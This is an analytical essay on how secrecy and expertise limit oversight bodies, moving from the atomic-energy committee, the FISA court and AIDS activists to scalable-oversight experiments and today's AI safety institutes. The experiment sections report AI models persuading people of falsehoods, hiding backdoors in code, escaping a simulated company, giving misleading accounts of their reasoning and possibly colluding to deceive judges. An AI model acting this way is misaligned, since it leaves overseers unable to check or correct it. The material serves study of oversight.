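Secrecy explains most of why outsiders were shut out of weapons oversight. Legislators couldn't debate the size of a stockpile when nobody would tell them what it was. Secrecy explains much less about civilian reactors, because that programme was unclassified and the committee published many of its hearings. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* describes a large collection of them, on subjects including health effects and nuclear waste. The AEC did withhold memos recording its staff's doubts, but it released them within months of a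 threatened lawsuit.

Lack of expertise was a barrier on reactor accidents, and it was expensive to overcome. Kendall and Ford spent about $200,000 on the dispute, much of which they raised themselves. But Congress could have hired an expert like Kendall at any time in the previous decade. Committees other than the joint committee had little reason to, because they could not have used his advice to write a bill.

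Exclusive jurisdiction therefore probably did more than expertise to keep other legislators out. It removed their incentive to learn about atomic energy, and their ignorance made deferring to the joint committee seem natural. The House Appropriations Committee, which had some power over the AEC, was the one that regularly fought the joint committee.

The joint committee itself did little about reactor safety, and jurisdiction does not explain why, because its members had the information, the staff and the authority to act. Congress had been voting money for safety research, but from 1965 to 1968 the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million of it, or 8.5 per cent. The committee also knew about the Idaho tests before the public did. Baker, who had a seat on the committee and a laboratory full of reactor experts in his home state, wanted to do something about the way Shaw ran safety research,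 but his colleagues turned him down. The most likely reason is a shared commitment to nuclear power, though some members may have believed that the risk was small, which was a reasonable view at the time.

### A model for overseeing intelligence

The joint committee's reputation had recovered enough by July 2004 for the 9/11 Commission to recommend it as a model. The commission called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional and proposed either a joint committee like the old one or a single committee in each house with power over both policy and spending. It also wanted members to serve indefinitely so that they could build expertise.

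There is a good case for using the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for intelligence oversight. The committee could keep a secret and act quickly, and its members stayed long enough to learn a hard subject. Few congressional committees have had as much influence over an agency. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, the Senate's historian, Richard Baker, said that it had the staff and authority it needed. A senior Republican aide in the Senate replied that a joint committee would weaken oversight of intelligence. Whether the model is a good one depends partly on the purpose of oversight, because the committee was very good at getting the Atomic Energy Commission to do more but much less good at questioning whether it should.

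The Congressional Research Service noted that the two existing intelligence committees already had the right to be "fully and currently informed", in the same words as the act of 1946. They had held that right since the 1970s without gaining power comparable to the joint committee's. The law had also given the joint committee sole control of its subject, and most of Congress had been content to leave it to the committee. In 2004 many legislators knew something about terrorism and nearly all cared about it, so they were unlikely to defer in the same way. The Senate did not adopt the joint committee model when it reorganised intelligence oversight that October.

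## Comparable cases: a surveillance court and AIDS drug trials

The members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy needed about three years to learn enough to impose their wishes on the Atomic Energy Commission. The judges of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court supervised a telephone surveillance programme for almost as long and still misunderstood how it worked. But by the early 1990s, AIDS activists with no scientific training had won voting seats on the committees that oversaw government drug research. Virology is at least as hard to learn as the workings of a telephone database, so technical difficulty alone cannot explain why the activists did better than the judges.

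### The alert list

The court consists of federal judges who meet in secret to rule on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance. On 24 May 2006 it first allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect American telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, and nearly all of them concerned people the FBI was not investigating. The court therefore allowed the agency to search the records for a number only if facts gave it a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to one of the programme's terrorist targets.

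The agency also had an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and a computer compared the list with incoming records every day. In August 2006, and again in later reports, the agency told the court that it listed a foreign number only after finding that the number met the standard. This was untrue. In mid-January 2009, the agency had approved 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list under the standard, or about 11 per cent, according to the court's order of 2 March 2009 (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009).

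Lawyers seem to have found the problem before engineers did. According to the U.S. government's *Memorandum of the United States* (2009), Justice Department officials discussed the alert list during a briefing at the agency on 9 January 2009. The government notified the court six days later.

The agency said that some of its staff had believed the condition applied only to records already in the archive, a reading the court said "strains credulity". It also said that the agency lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, but none of them corrected the mistake. The agency admitted that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

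The agency's analysts were confused too. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched the records without knowing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The agency changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately, but two analysts still searched with 280 unapproved numbers that winter.

A judge with a degree in computer science would probably have been misled too, because she would have read the same false reports. In Weber's terms, the court mostly lacked official information rather than technical knowledge. Checking the claim about the list required no engineering. If the court had asked to see the written findings on three numbers picked at random from the list, the chance that all three would have passed was about 1 in 800, assuming the share of approved numbers was the same as in January 2009.

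Technical complexity mattered more with another automated tool, which had searched the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The agency noticed this only in February 2009, after its director ordered a review of the whole system. Technical, legal and operational experts diagrammed how the data moved and examined each component, and the NSA (2013) later released their review. The court could have ordered such a review years earlier but had no reason to think it needed one.

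Once it knew, the court restricted the agency's use of the records. It wrote that it "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor the programme and that it no longer had the necessary confidence. The agency could keep collecting records, which the government insisted were vital, but could search them for intelligence only with permission in each case or in an emergency that threatened someone's life. When the court asked what the programme had achieved, the government cited 275 reports to the FBI and three preliminary investigations. The court replied that merely opening an investigation did not seem particularly significant.

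The judge needed no technical knowledge to ask about results or to restrict the searches. But he could not confirm that the agency had repaired its system, and he wrote that nobody inside or outside the agency could yet do so with adequate certainty.

### Outside advisers

The public learned about the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former systems analyst at the agency, leaked secret documents. Two years later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. *Reforming 702*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, explains that the Act requires the court to appoint an outside adviser, called an amicus curiae or friend of the court, when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the court finds an appointment inappropriate. The court may also appoint advisers in other cases. Advisers can be technical experts as well as lawyers.

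The first adviser was Preston Burton, a criminal defence lawyer known for his work with accused spies, according to The Intercept's *Secret Surveillance Court Picks First Outsider* (2015). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Appointing an Amicus Curiae* (2015) notes that the Justice Department's security staff had confirmed he was eligible to see classified information. The department also presents the government's case to the court, so one side has some control over who may argue against it. There is no sign that the department used this control unfairly in Burton's case.

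The court named a standing panel of five that November, all of them lawyers, according to Packet Storm's *America's super-secret court names five lawyers as public advocates*. In 2017 several senators asked the court to appoint a technical adviser too. Its presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, replied that she could not find one, according to *USA Freedom Act Scofflaw Rosemary Collyer Claims She Can't Find a Tech Expert* (2017), on the critical blog emptywheel.

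Earlier that year Collyer had ruled on a technically difficult internet surveillance programme without any outside adviser. The blog post *If a Tech Amicus Falls in the Woods but Rosemary Collyer Ignores It* (2017) complains that her ruling forbade the agency to search the content of certain messages but did not define "content". It argues that Marc Zwillinger, one of the five lawyers, would have raised this problem because he had done so in an earlier case. This is a hostile writer's guess about a hearing that never took place, but a lawyer who knows the field could plausibly notice an undefined technical term and ask the court to call an engineer.

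Advisers have helped the court with some technical subjects. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* lists partly automated vetting of immigrants and a "highly sensitive technique" for collecting communications. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a study of the first five years, calls the record "mixed at best" and finds several apparently new or significant cases in which the court appointed nobody. The study could use only declassified decisions, so it may have missed appointments or refusals. Mauskopf (2021), the head of the courts' administrative office, told Congress that the official count for 2020 was also one appointment short.

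The advisers would probably not have prevented the failure of 2006 to 2009. Congress wanted them mainly for new questions of law, but the false statements about the alert list concerned facts and appeared in routine reports. An adviser could have questioned the agency's reading of the court's condition, but only if someone had told her what that reading was.

### How AIDS activists learned the field

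In the mid-1980s doctors had no effective treatment for AIDS, and many patients could get experimental drugs only by joining a clinical trial. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Epstein (1995) used documents and interviews to explain how patients and their allies came to influence those trials. Many of these patients and allies belonged to ACT UP, a protest group whose members included people with AIDS.

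The activists usually started with the plan for a particular trial that patients were considering joining. From there they worked back to learn how the drug acted, and then the biology of the virus. They also found out which agencies and committees made the decisions. They went to scientific conferences and got help from sympathetic doctors and researchers.

Mark Harrington, one of the leaders in New York, had studied German art and film at Harvard. He stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein in San Francisco took home a stack of papers about a foot high on a single substance and understood none of it. After reading it about ten times, she decided medicine was a subculture like surfing, with jargon that anyone could pick up.

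Some of the scientists were impressed. Douglas Richman, a virologist, said that Harrington's first talk to his research group was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for giving it, but that Harrington later became a sophisticated and important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute in charge of the trials, thought that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and that others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

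### Changing the trials

Researchers wanted "clean" data from patients as alike as possible, so they often turned away people who had taken other drugs. Terry Sutton was going blind from an infection common in people with AIDS. He could not join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight, because he had already taken another one. Other patients lied to get into trials or secretly took additional medicines. The activists, who knew better than many researchers what patients in trials were really doing, argued that the strict rules were making the data less reliable.

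The activists won broader entry criteria, a wider range of patients and permission for patients to take other medicines during a trial. They borrowed part of their argument. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials from "pragmatic" ones that resemble ordinary medical practice, and an activist newsletter took up the idea five years later. Many of the changes were already normal in cancer trials. Like the critics of the AEC's cooling standards, the activists gained a good deal by joining an argument that specialists were already having.

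Researchers also needed the activists' cooperation. A trial fails if too few patients enrol or if they ignore its rules, and the activists persuaded researchers that they could influence both enrolment and compliance. This gave patients power, since they could refuse to take part and were organised enough to do it together. Demonstrations of more than 1,000 people, at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and the National Institutes of Health in 1990, made the activists' claim more convincing.

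By the mid-1990s, activists were full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. They also sat on hospital review boards and on a national board that the Clinton administration had set up to oversee all AIDS research. Fauci said officials had expected activists to help them judge how the public would react. This expectation may have helped activists gain seats, but Epstein attributes most of the seats to pressure from the activists.

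### "Lay experts" and "lay lay" activists

As the leading activists learned more, they grew apart from the rest of the movement. Epstein borrows a description of ACT UP in New York as divided between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. In 1988 activists wrote that giving a placebo to any seriously ill patient was unethical. By 1994 nearly all of those who specialised in treatment accepted placebos when no drug was known to work. Some of their colleagues thought they had been swayed by the prestige of science, and such disputes contributed to splits in several cities.

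Michels would have expected the gap, since the activists' self-education created an elite, as he thought the Berlin party school had. He also expected such an elite to pursue its own interests, but Epstein found "little or no evidence" that researchers and officials had co-opted the activists in any fundamental sense. Much of Epstein's evidence on this point comes from leading activists and the scientists they worked with, who had reason to think well of the arrangement.

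It is hard to tell whether activists came to accept placebos because researchers had won them over or because they had understood the case for them. Learning seems the better explanation, since patients badly needed to know which drugs worked.

 

Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men from communities that already included doctors and scientists. One former activist told Epstein that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. The movement lowered the barriers much more for people with time and education than for other patients.

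### Talking physics without doing it

The sociologists Collins and Evans distinguished two kinds of specialist knowledge in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently and make sound technical judgements about it without being able to practise it. Managers of large scientific projects often rely on interactional expertise, and it might be enough for an overseer.

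Harry Collins had studied physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, since 1972, but he could not do their calculations or build their equipment. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins 2016) describes a test, published in 2006, in which a specialist sent seven non-mathematical questions to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist. Nine more specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two chose Collins as the physicist.

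This was one unusually experienced outsider, and the ban on mathematics helped him. He repeated the test in 2015 with eight questions and more people. Markers gave each answer from one to four points, so the highest possible score was 32. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, gives these results:

| Who answered | Score from specialists | Score from social scientists who knew Collins' work | Score from other social scientists |
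|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Physicists and astronomers in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins' work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The social scientists in the last column could hardly tell specialists from anyone else. They had every answer in front of them, so what they faced was almost purely a checking barrier. Two physicists from other fields did little better on average. The two people who knew Collins' work could not answer the questions well, but they ranked the groups much as the specialists did. With so few people, this is only a hint that people can learn to judge answers before they can produce them.

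Interactional expertise is hard to keep up. Collins thought the specialists had got one question wrong, then found that his own answer was about ten years out of date. He also knew fewer of the people in the field. Of the 45 people who wrote the emails he saved about a new discovery, he roughly knew 20, and he guessed that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. He found it hard to decide how seriously to take emails from people he didn't know.

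An overseer who learned a field this way would have to spend years with the people she was supposed to check. Collins writes that he came to like the physicists "and like their project". This was harmless in a sociologist, but similar sympathy probably made the Joint Committee slow to question reactor safety.

### Why the activists got further than the judges

The activists could read the plans for a trial before it began and its results in journals afterwards, and other researchers could dispute those results. The court received secret reports that only the government could write. No independent specialist could contradict them, and an improper search of telephone records leaves no trace that anyone outside the agency can see.

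Many AIDS activists faced an early death or were watching friends die, so they had a strong reason to study virology. The people whose records the agency searched did not know about the searches, so they could not have studied the system. In the surveillance case, urgency weakened scrutiny, because the court let collection continue partly on the government's word that national security depended on it.

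Events after the 2013 leaks suggest that secrecy was the main obstacle to outsiders in the surveillance case. The bulk programme had run for seven years with almost no public challenge, but within two years of its exposure Congress voted to end the agency's bulk collection of telephone records. Legislators could object to what the system collected without understanding its architecture. It is less certain that outsiders could have checked the agency's compliance with more detailed rules, given how much trouble its own staff had.

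Neither case is strong evidence of how often expertise closes oversight bodies to outsiders. Epstein describes the AIDS movement as the first in the United States to turn patients into expert activists on a large scale, so its outcome is a poor guide to how most such attempts end. The public knows about the court's difficulties because the government eventually reported its own violations and later had to release the documents. An agency that never noticed its mistakes would have left no such record.

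The cases also differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Nobody can say, for example, whether patients as determined as Harrington and Lein would have made any progress if the trial plans had been classified.

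## Experiments on weaker judges checking stronger experts

In a laboratory, researchers can hide a document from some judges and not others, or show it to everyone and compare judges of different ability. They then count how often each judge reaches the right verdict. Nobody could have run a similar experiment on the AIDS trials by classifying the plans to see whether the activists would still have learned virology.

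Most of these experiments come from research on scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a more capable system. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the advisers are usually language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which in most experiments is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is also in a consultancy, though chatbots are usually right more than half the time.

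### Recent results

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on subjects outside their expertise, using two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. About half the participants started with a false belief about their subject. For example, someone who thought that supersonic aircraft had never existed might have to say whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research.

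People chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent of the time after. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate clearly helped, but it only moved the judges from below the 50 per cent expected from guessing to somewhat above it.

Judges who felt sure after reading a debate were right more often. All the judges who had read a debate on the statement, including those who later discussed it in groups, were right 61.3 per cent of the time. Those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time. An overseer could use this by putting off decisions she is unsure about, but only 28 per cent of the judgements were that confident, so she would put off most of them.

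The researchers then combined the votes of small groups. The group's choice was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting group members discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. This is some reason for an oversight board to record its members' votes before they talk, while their opinions are still independent in Goldman's sense.

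AI judges had mixed results. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that could be chance. Carro and colleagues also set up panels of seven AI judges and gave some of them false beliefs. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Boards that recruit everyone from the same laboratory might have a similar problem to the single-model panels, although people from one laboratory differ more than copies of a model do.

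*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why AI judges sometimes gain nothing. In the experiment, one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a second, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model, which could see all of this, then judged the solution. In three of the five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

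The critic helped when it recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. One of the judges that benefited could solve only an eighth of the puzzles alone. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but this result suggests that an overseer can sometimes check work she could not do. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Rebuttals added nothing measurable, although they are important in Krishna and Morgan's theory.

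### The hidden-passage task

Earlier experiments handicapped the judge differently, by giving only the debaters the text they were arguing about. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long, each with a hard question and two possible answers.

Suppose the question is why a pilot turned back, and the possible answers are that he was short of fuel or that he lost his nerve. The judge has no evidence yet, so she starts at about 50 per cent for each. The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement can be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of exact quotations. The software highlights the quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine. One debater quotes the pilot complaining about an empty tank, and the other quotes a mechanic who later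 finds the tank half full. The judge can then comment or ask a question, and she gives a new probability, say 70 per cent that he lost his nerve. She can stop there or accept a small penalty to hear another round.

The judge's score, before any penalty, is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she assigned to the right answer. If she stops when she is 70 per cent sure of an answer, she scores −0.51 if it is right and −1.74 if it is wrong. If she had claimed to be 95 per cent sure, she would have scored −0.07 or −4.32. Because confident mistakes lose so many points, she does best, on average, by reporting what she believes.

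The 19 participants, most of them from a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The researchers also tried the AI model GPT-4 as a consultant. Over 413 sessions, judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates between people and 74 per cent of the consultancies with a human consultant. Debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average. Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of all consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

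GPT-4 did no better as a pair of debaters than as a single consultant, partly because it was bad at defending wrong answers. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much clearer results from a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their final test used 953 judgements by people who had been trained and screened with a test.

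| Judges and advisers | Correct without help | Correct with one adviser | Correct with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| People judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by having them write several arguments and use the most convincing one. AI judges then became more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancies. The added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the truth, but it helped consultants more when they were wrong. The result depended on the verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could have made up a different story without the judge being able to tell.

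### Missing texts and missing skills

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared judges that had less information than their advisers with judges that had less ability. AI models served as both advisers and judges on nine sets of 128 questions. For some sets, only the advisers could read the article containing the answer. For others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the advisers saw but was usually a weaker model.

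When the article was hidden, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than without help. When nothing was hidden, debates helped weaker judges little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better answering alone.

A judge who lacks a text faces an access barrier. A debater can show her the missing line, which she can then understand as well as he does, and his opponent has a reason to show her whatever he leaves out. The judge faces a checking barrier when she has the whole proof but cannot follow it. Her advisers can only give her more arguments about the same proof, and she needs the skill she lacks to evaluate them.

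Advisers can still help with a checking barrier if they reduce the dispute to something the judge can check herself. In the programming tasks that Elasky and colleagues used, a critic could name an input that would make the program fail, and testing one input is much easier than understanding the whole program. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes this further by having the advisers work together to narrow their disagreement to simple points, instead of each trying to win. Kendall did something similar in the reactor dispute when he concentrated on whether the fuel rods would keep their shape.

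If secrecy is the main obstacle, releasing the documents is probably better than arranging a debate about them. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could read the article.

### Oversight across a widening gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight gets harder as the system under oversight gets more capable. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and her opponent's is H, her chance of winning is

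1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. A model's general ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers rated the models separately for each game.

They then calculated what would happen in a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still. Every link has to hold. If each of three links holds 80 per cent of the time, all three hold only 51 per cent of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the last system, the best chains had these estimated chances of success:

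| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |
| Backdoor code | Find a flaw that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |

The debate itself contributed almost nothing at that gap, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, though debate seems to do best by far. In most of the games, success fell further as the gap grew.

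Models with greater general ability were better judges but not better debaters. When the task involved hidden flaws in code, extra ability helped attackers more than overseers. Overseers may therefore keep up with stronger systems for longer in some kinds of work than in others. The percentages come from older models playing simplified games, often under instructions to misbehave, so they are a poor guide to how often oversight of a real system would fail.

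### Persuasive advisers

Advisers can also become more persuasive without becoming more truthful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after chatting by text with a person or an AI that argued for it.

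Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about a neutral subject did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Some returned for eight hours of coaching and could practise against the same AI, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than it did.

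The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

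The most worrying result for oversight is that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check them.

Khan and colleagues limited a whole debate to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, so debate may have worked partly because the rules took away the AI's main advantage, its speed. An oversight body could set similar limits and take a week to check what it had read.

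The persuasion experiments also had no opponent to answer the AI, and the listeners had no duty to check anything. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer could sign a licence before the effect faded.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions that, unlike policy opinions, have an agreed right answer. When people were unsure of the answer, AI persuaded them of a falsehood as easily as of the truth. It was less successful at arguing for a falsehood when they were already confident of the truth. But confidence by itself was little protection, because 45 per cent of the answers people had given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

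A little algebra shows why a judge who can be persuaded of anything gains nothing from advice. Suppose that an adviser is equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Let r be the chance that the judge accepts his answer when it is right, and w the chance that she accepts it when it is wrong. Her accuracy is

½r + ½(1 − w) = ½ + (r − w)/2.

If r is 0.9 and w is 0.4, the judge is right 75 per cent of the time, close to the result for consultancies with human advisers. If a more persuasive adviser raises w to 0.9 as well, her accuracy drops to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Adding an opponent does not help if he is equally persuasive whether right or wrong, because the judge will then believe whichever of them argues better.

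Most real advisers are right more than half the time, which makes the problem harder to notice. When Kenton and colleagues let a consultant choose its own answer on the tasks with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, but judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who accepts all of such an adviser's answers is also right 84 per cent of the time, but she catches none of his mistakes, so she has formal authority without real authority. When an opponent was present, judges caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

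Michael and colleagues note that language models can give misleading explanations of how they reason, so an overseer may not be able to catch a dishonest AI by reading its written reasoning.

### Conditions the experiments leave out

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge, so they use questions that have already been settled. Oversight bodies often have to decide open questions, such as what a very small dose of radiation does. Michael and colleagues also told their judges the right answer after every session so they could learn from their mistakes, whereas a nuclear regulator may wait decades to find out whether she was right about a rare accident.

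The tasks were short as well. Debates between people averaged fewer than three rounds, and participants in the study by Carro and colleagues each judged a single debate. Kendall had half a year to study the cooling standards, so the experiments probably underestimate what a determined outsider can learn to check. They also leave out the sympathy an overseer can develop over years with the people she is supposed to check.

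Nobody's career depended on the verdict in these experiments. The human debaters argued for whichever answer they were given, and they risked nothing worse than a low place on a leaderboard. By contrast, Morris Rosen lost his position at the Atomic Energy Commission after he questioned the cooling standards. The debaters also had no reason to protect each other, whereas two engineers who hope to work for the same company may both keep quiet about its mistakes. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced AI debaters might likewise work together to deceive the judge.

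Hiding a story from the judge is also much less restrictive than official secrecy. An honest debater could quote any line, and the software confirmed that the quote was genuine, whereas an engineer who quoted a classified document might go to prison.

Finally, the researchers gave every judge in a debate a second adviser who knew as much as the first and had a strong incentive to contradict him, whereas the citizens' groups in the reactor dispute had to find such an adviser themselves.

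## Who can enter and check AI oversight bodies today

Some governments have begun to employ their own advisers to check AI developers' claims. The best-funded group is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff test new models before release, but only if the developer agrees, because no British law requires a company to share a model. Most private evaluators also need the developer's permission.

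### Seventeen days without new models

AISI began work in November 2023 and describes itself as a directorate of the British science ministry. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AISI. This was the second time in a month that it had withheld a model from the institute, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed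 American official, who said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The administration then changed its mind. By 11 October developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

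AISI lost some of its access for those 17 days while its staff's expertise stayed the same, so the episode comes unusually close to isolating the effect of access. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute still saw some of the most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The lost access may have done no harm, but AISI had no legal means of restoring it.

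The British government's October budget has since given AISI an extra £120 million and provided £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The money will pay for staff and computers, but it does not entitle anyone to see a model. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. In the meantime, he was asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

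### The American centre stops publishing

AISI's American counterpart is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's November report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

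CAISSI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. AP compares this with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars and share the results with the public. Car buyers can use those results without knowing any engineering. Without published reports, even legislators and journalists who understand AI well cannot use CAISSI's findings.

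Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October, citing the news site The Information, that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Some critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could be right, because an adviser can gain influence by avoiding unwelcome conclusions.

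The centre's leaders have been easy to remove. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been acting director since (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November. Qualified candidates may be scarce, but the job may also be unattractive because two people have left it so quickly.

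Officials with little technical background have held considerable power over American AI policy. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI until earlier in 2026, came from technology investing. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, a lawyer and the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". These appointments are evidence against the claim that expertise decides who may oversee AI. But Clayton may have only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to make decisions without effective control over them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy. If so, it is becoming harder for the public to see what Clayton does, even though he was appointed without technical training.

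### Binding requests in Europe

The European Union has legal powers over AI developers that Britain lacks. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and ask for access to their source code. If a developer refuses or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

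The AI Office still has to know what to ask for, whereas the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a right to be kept informed without asking. If the Office requests a particular set of test results, it will not learn about other tests that its staff haven't heard of.

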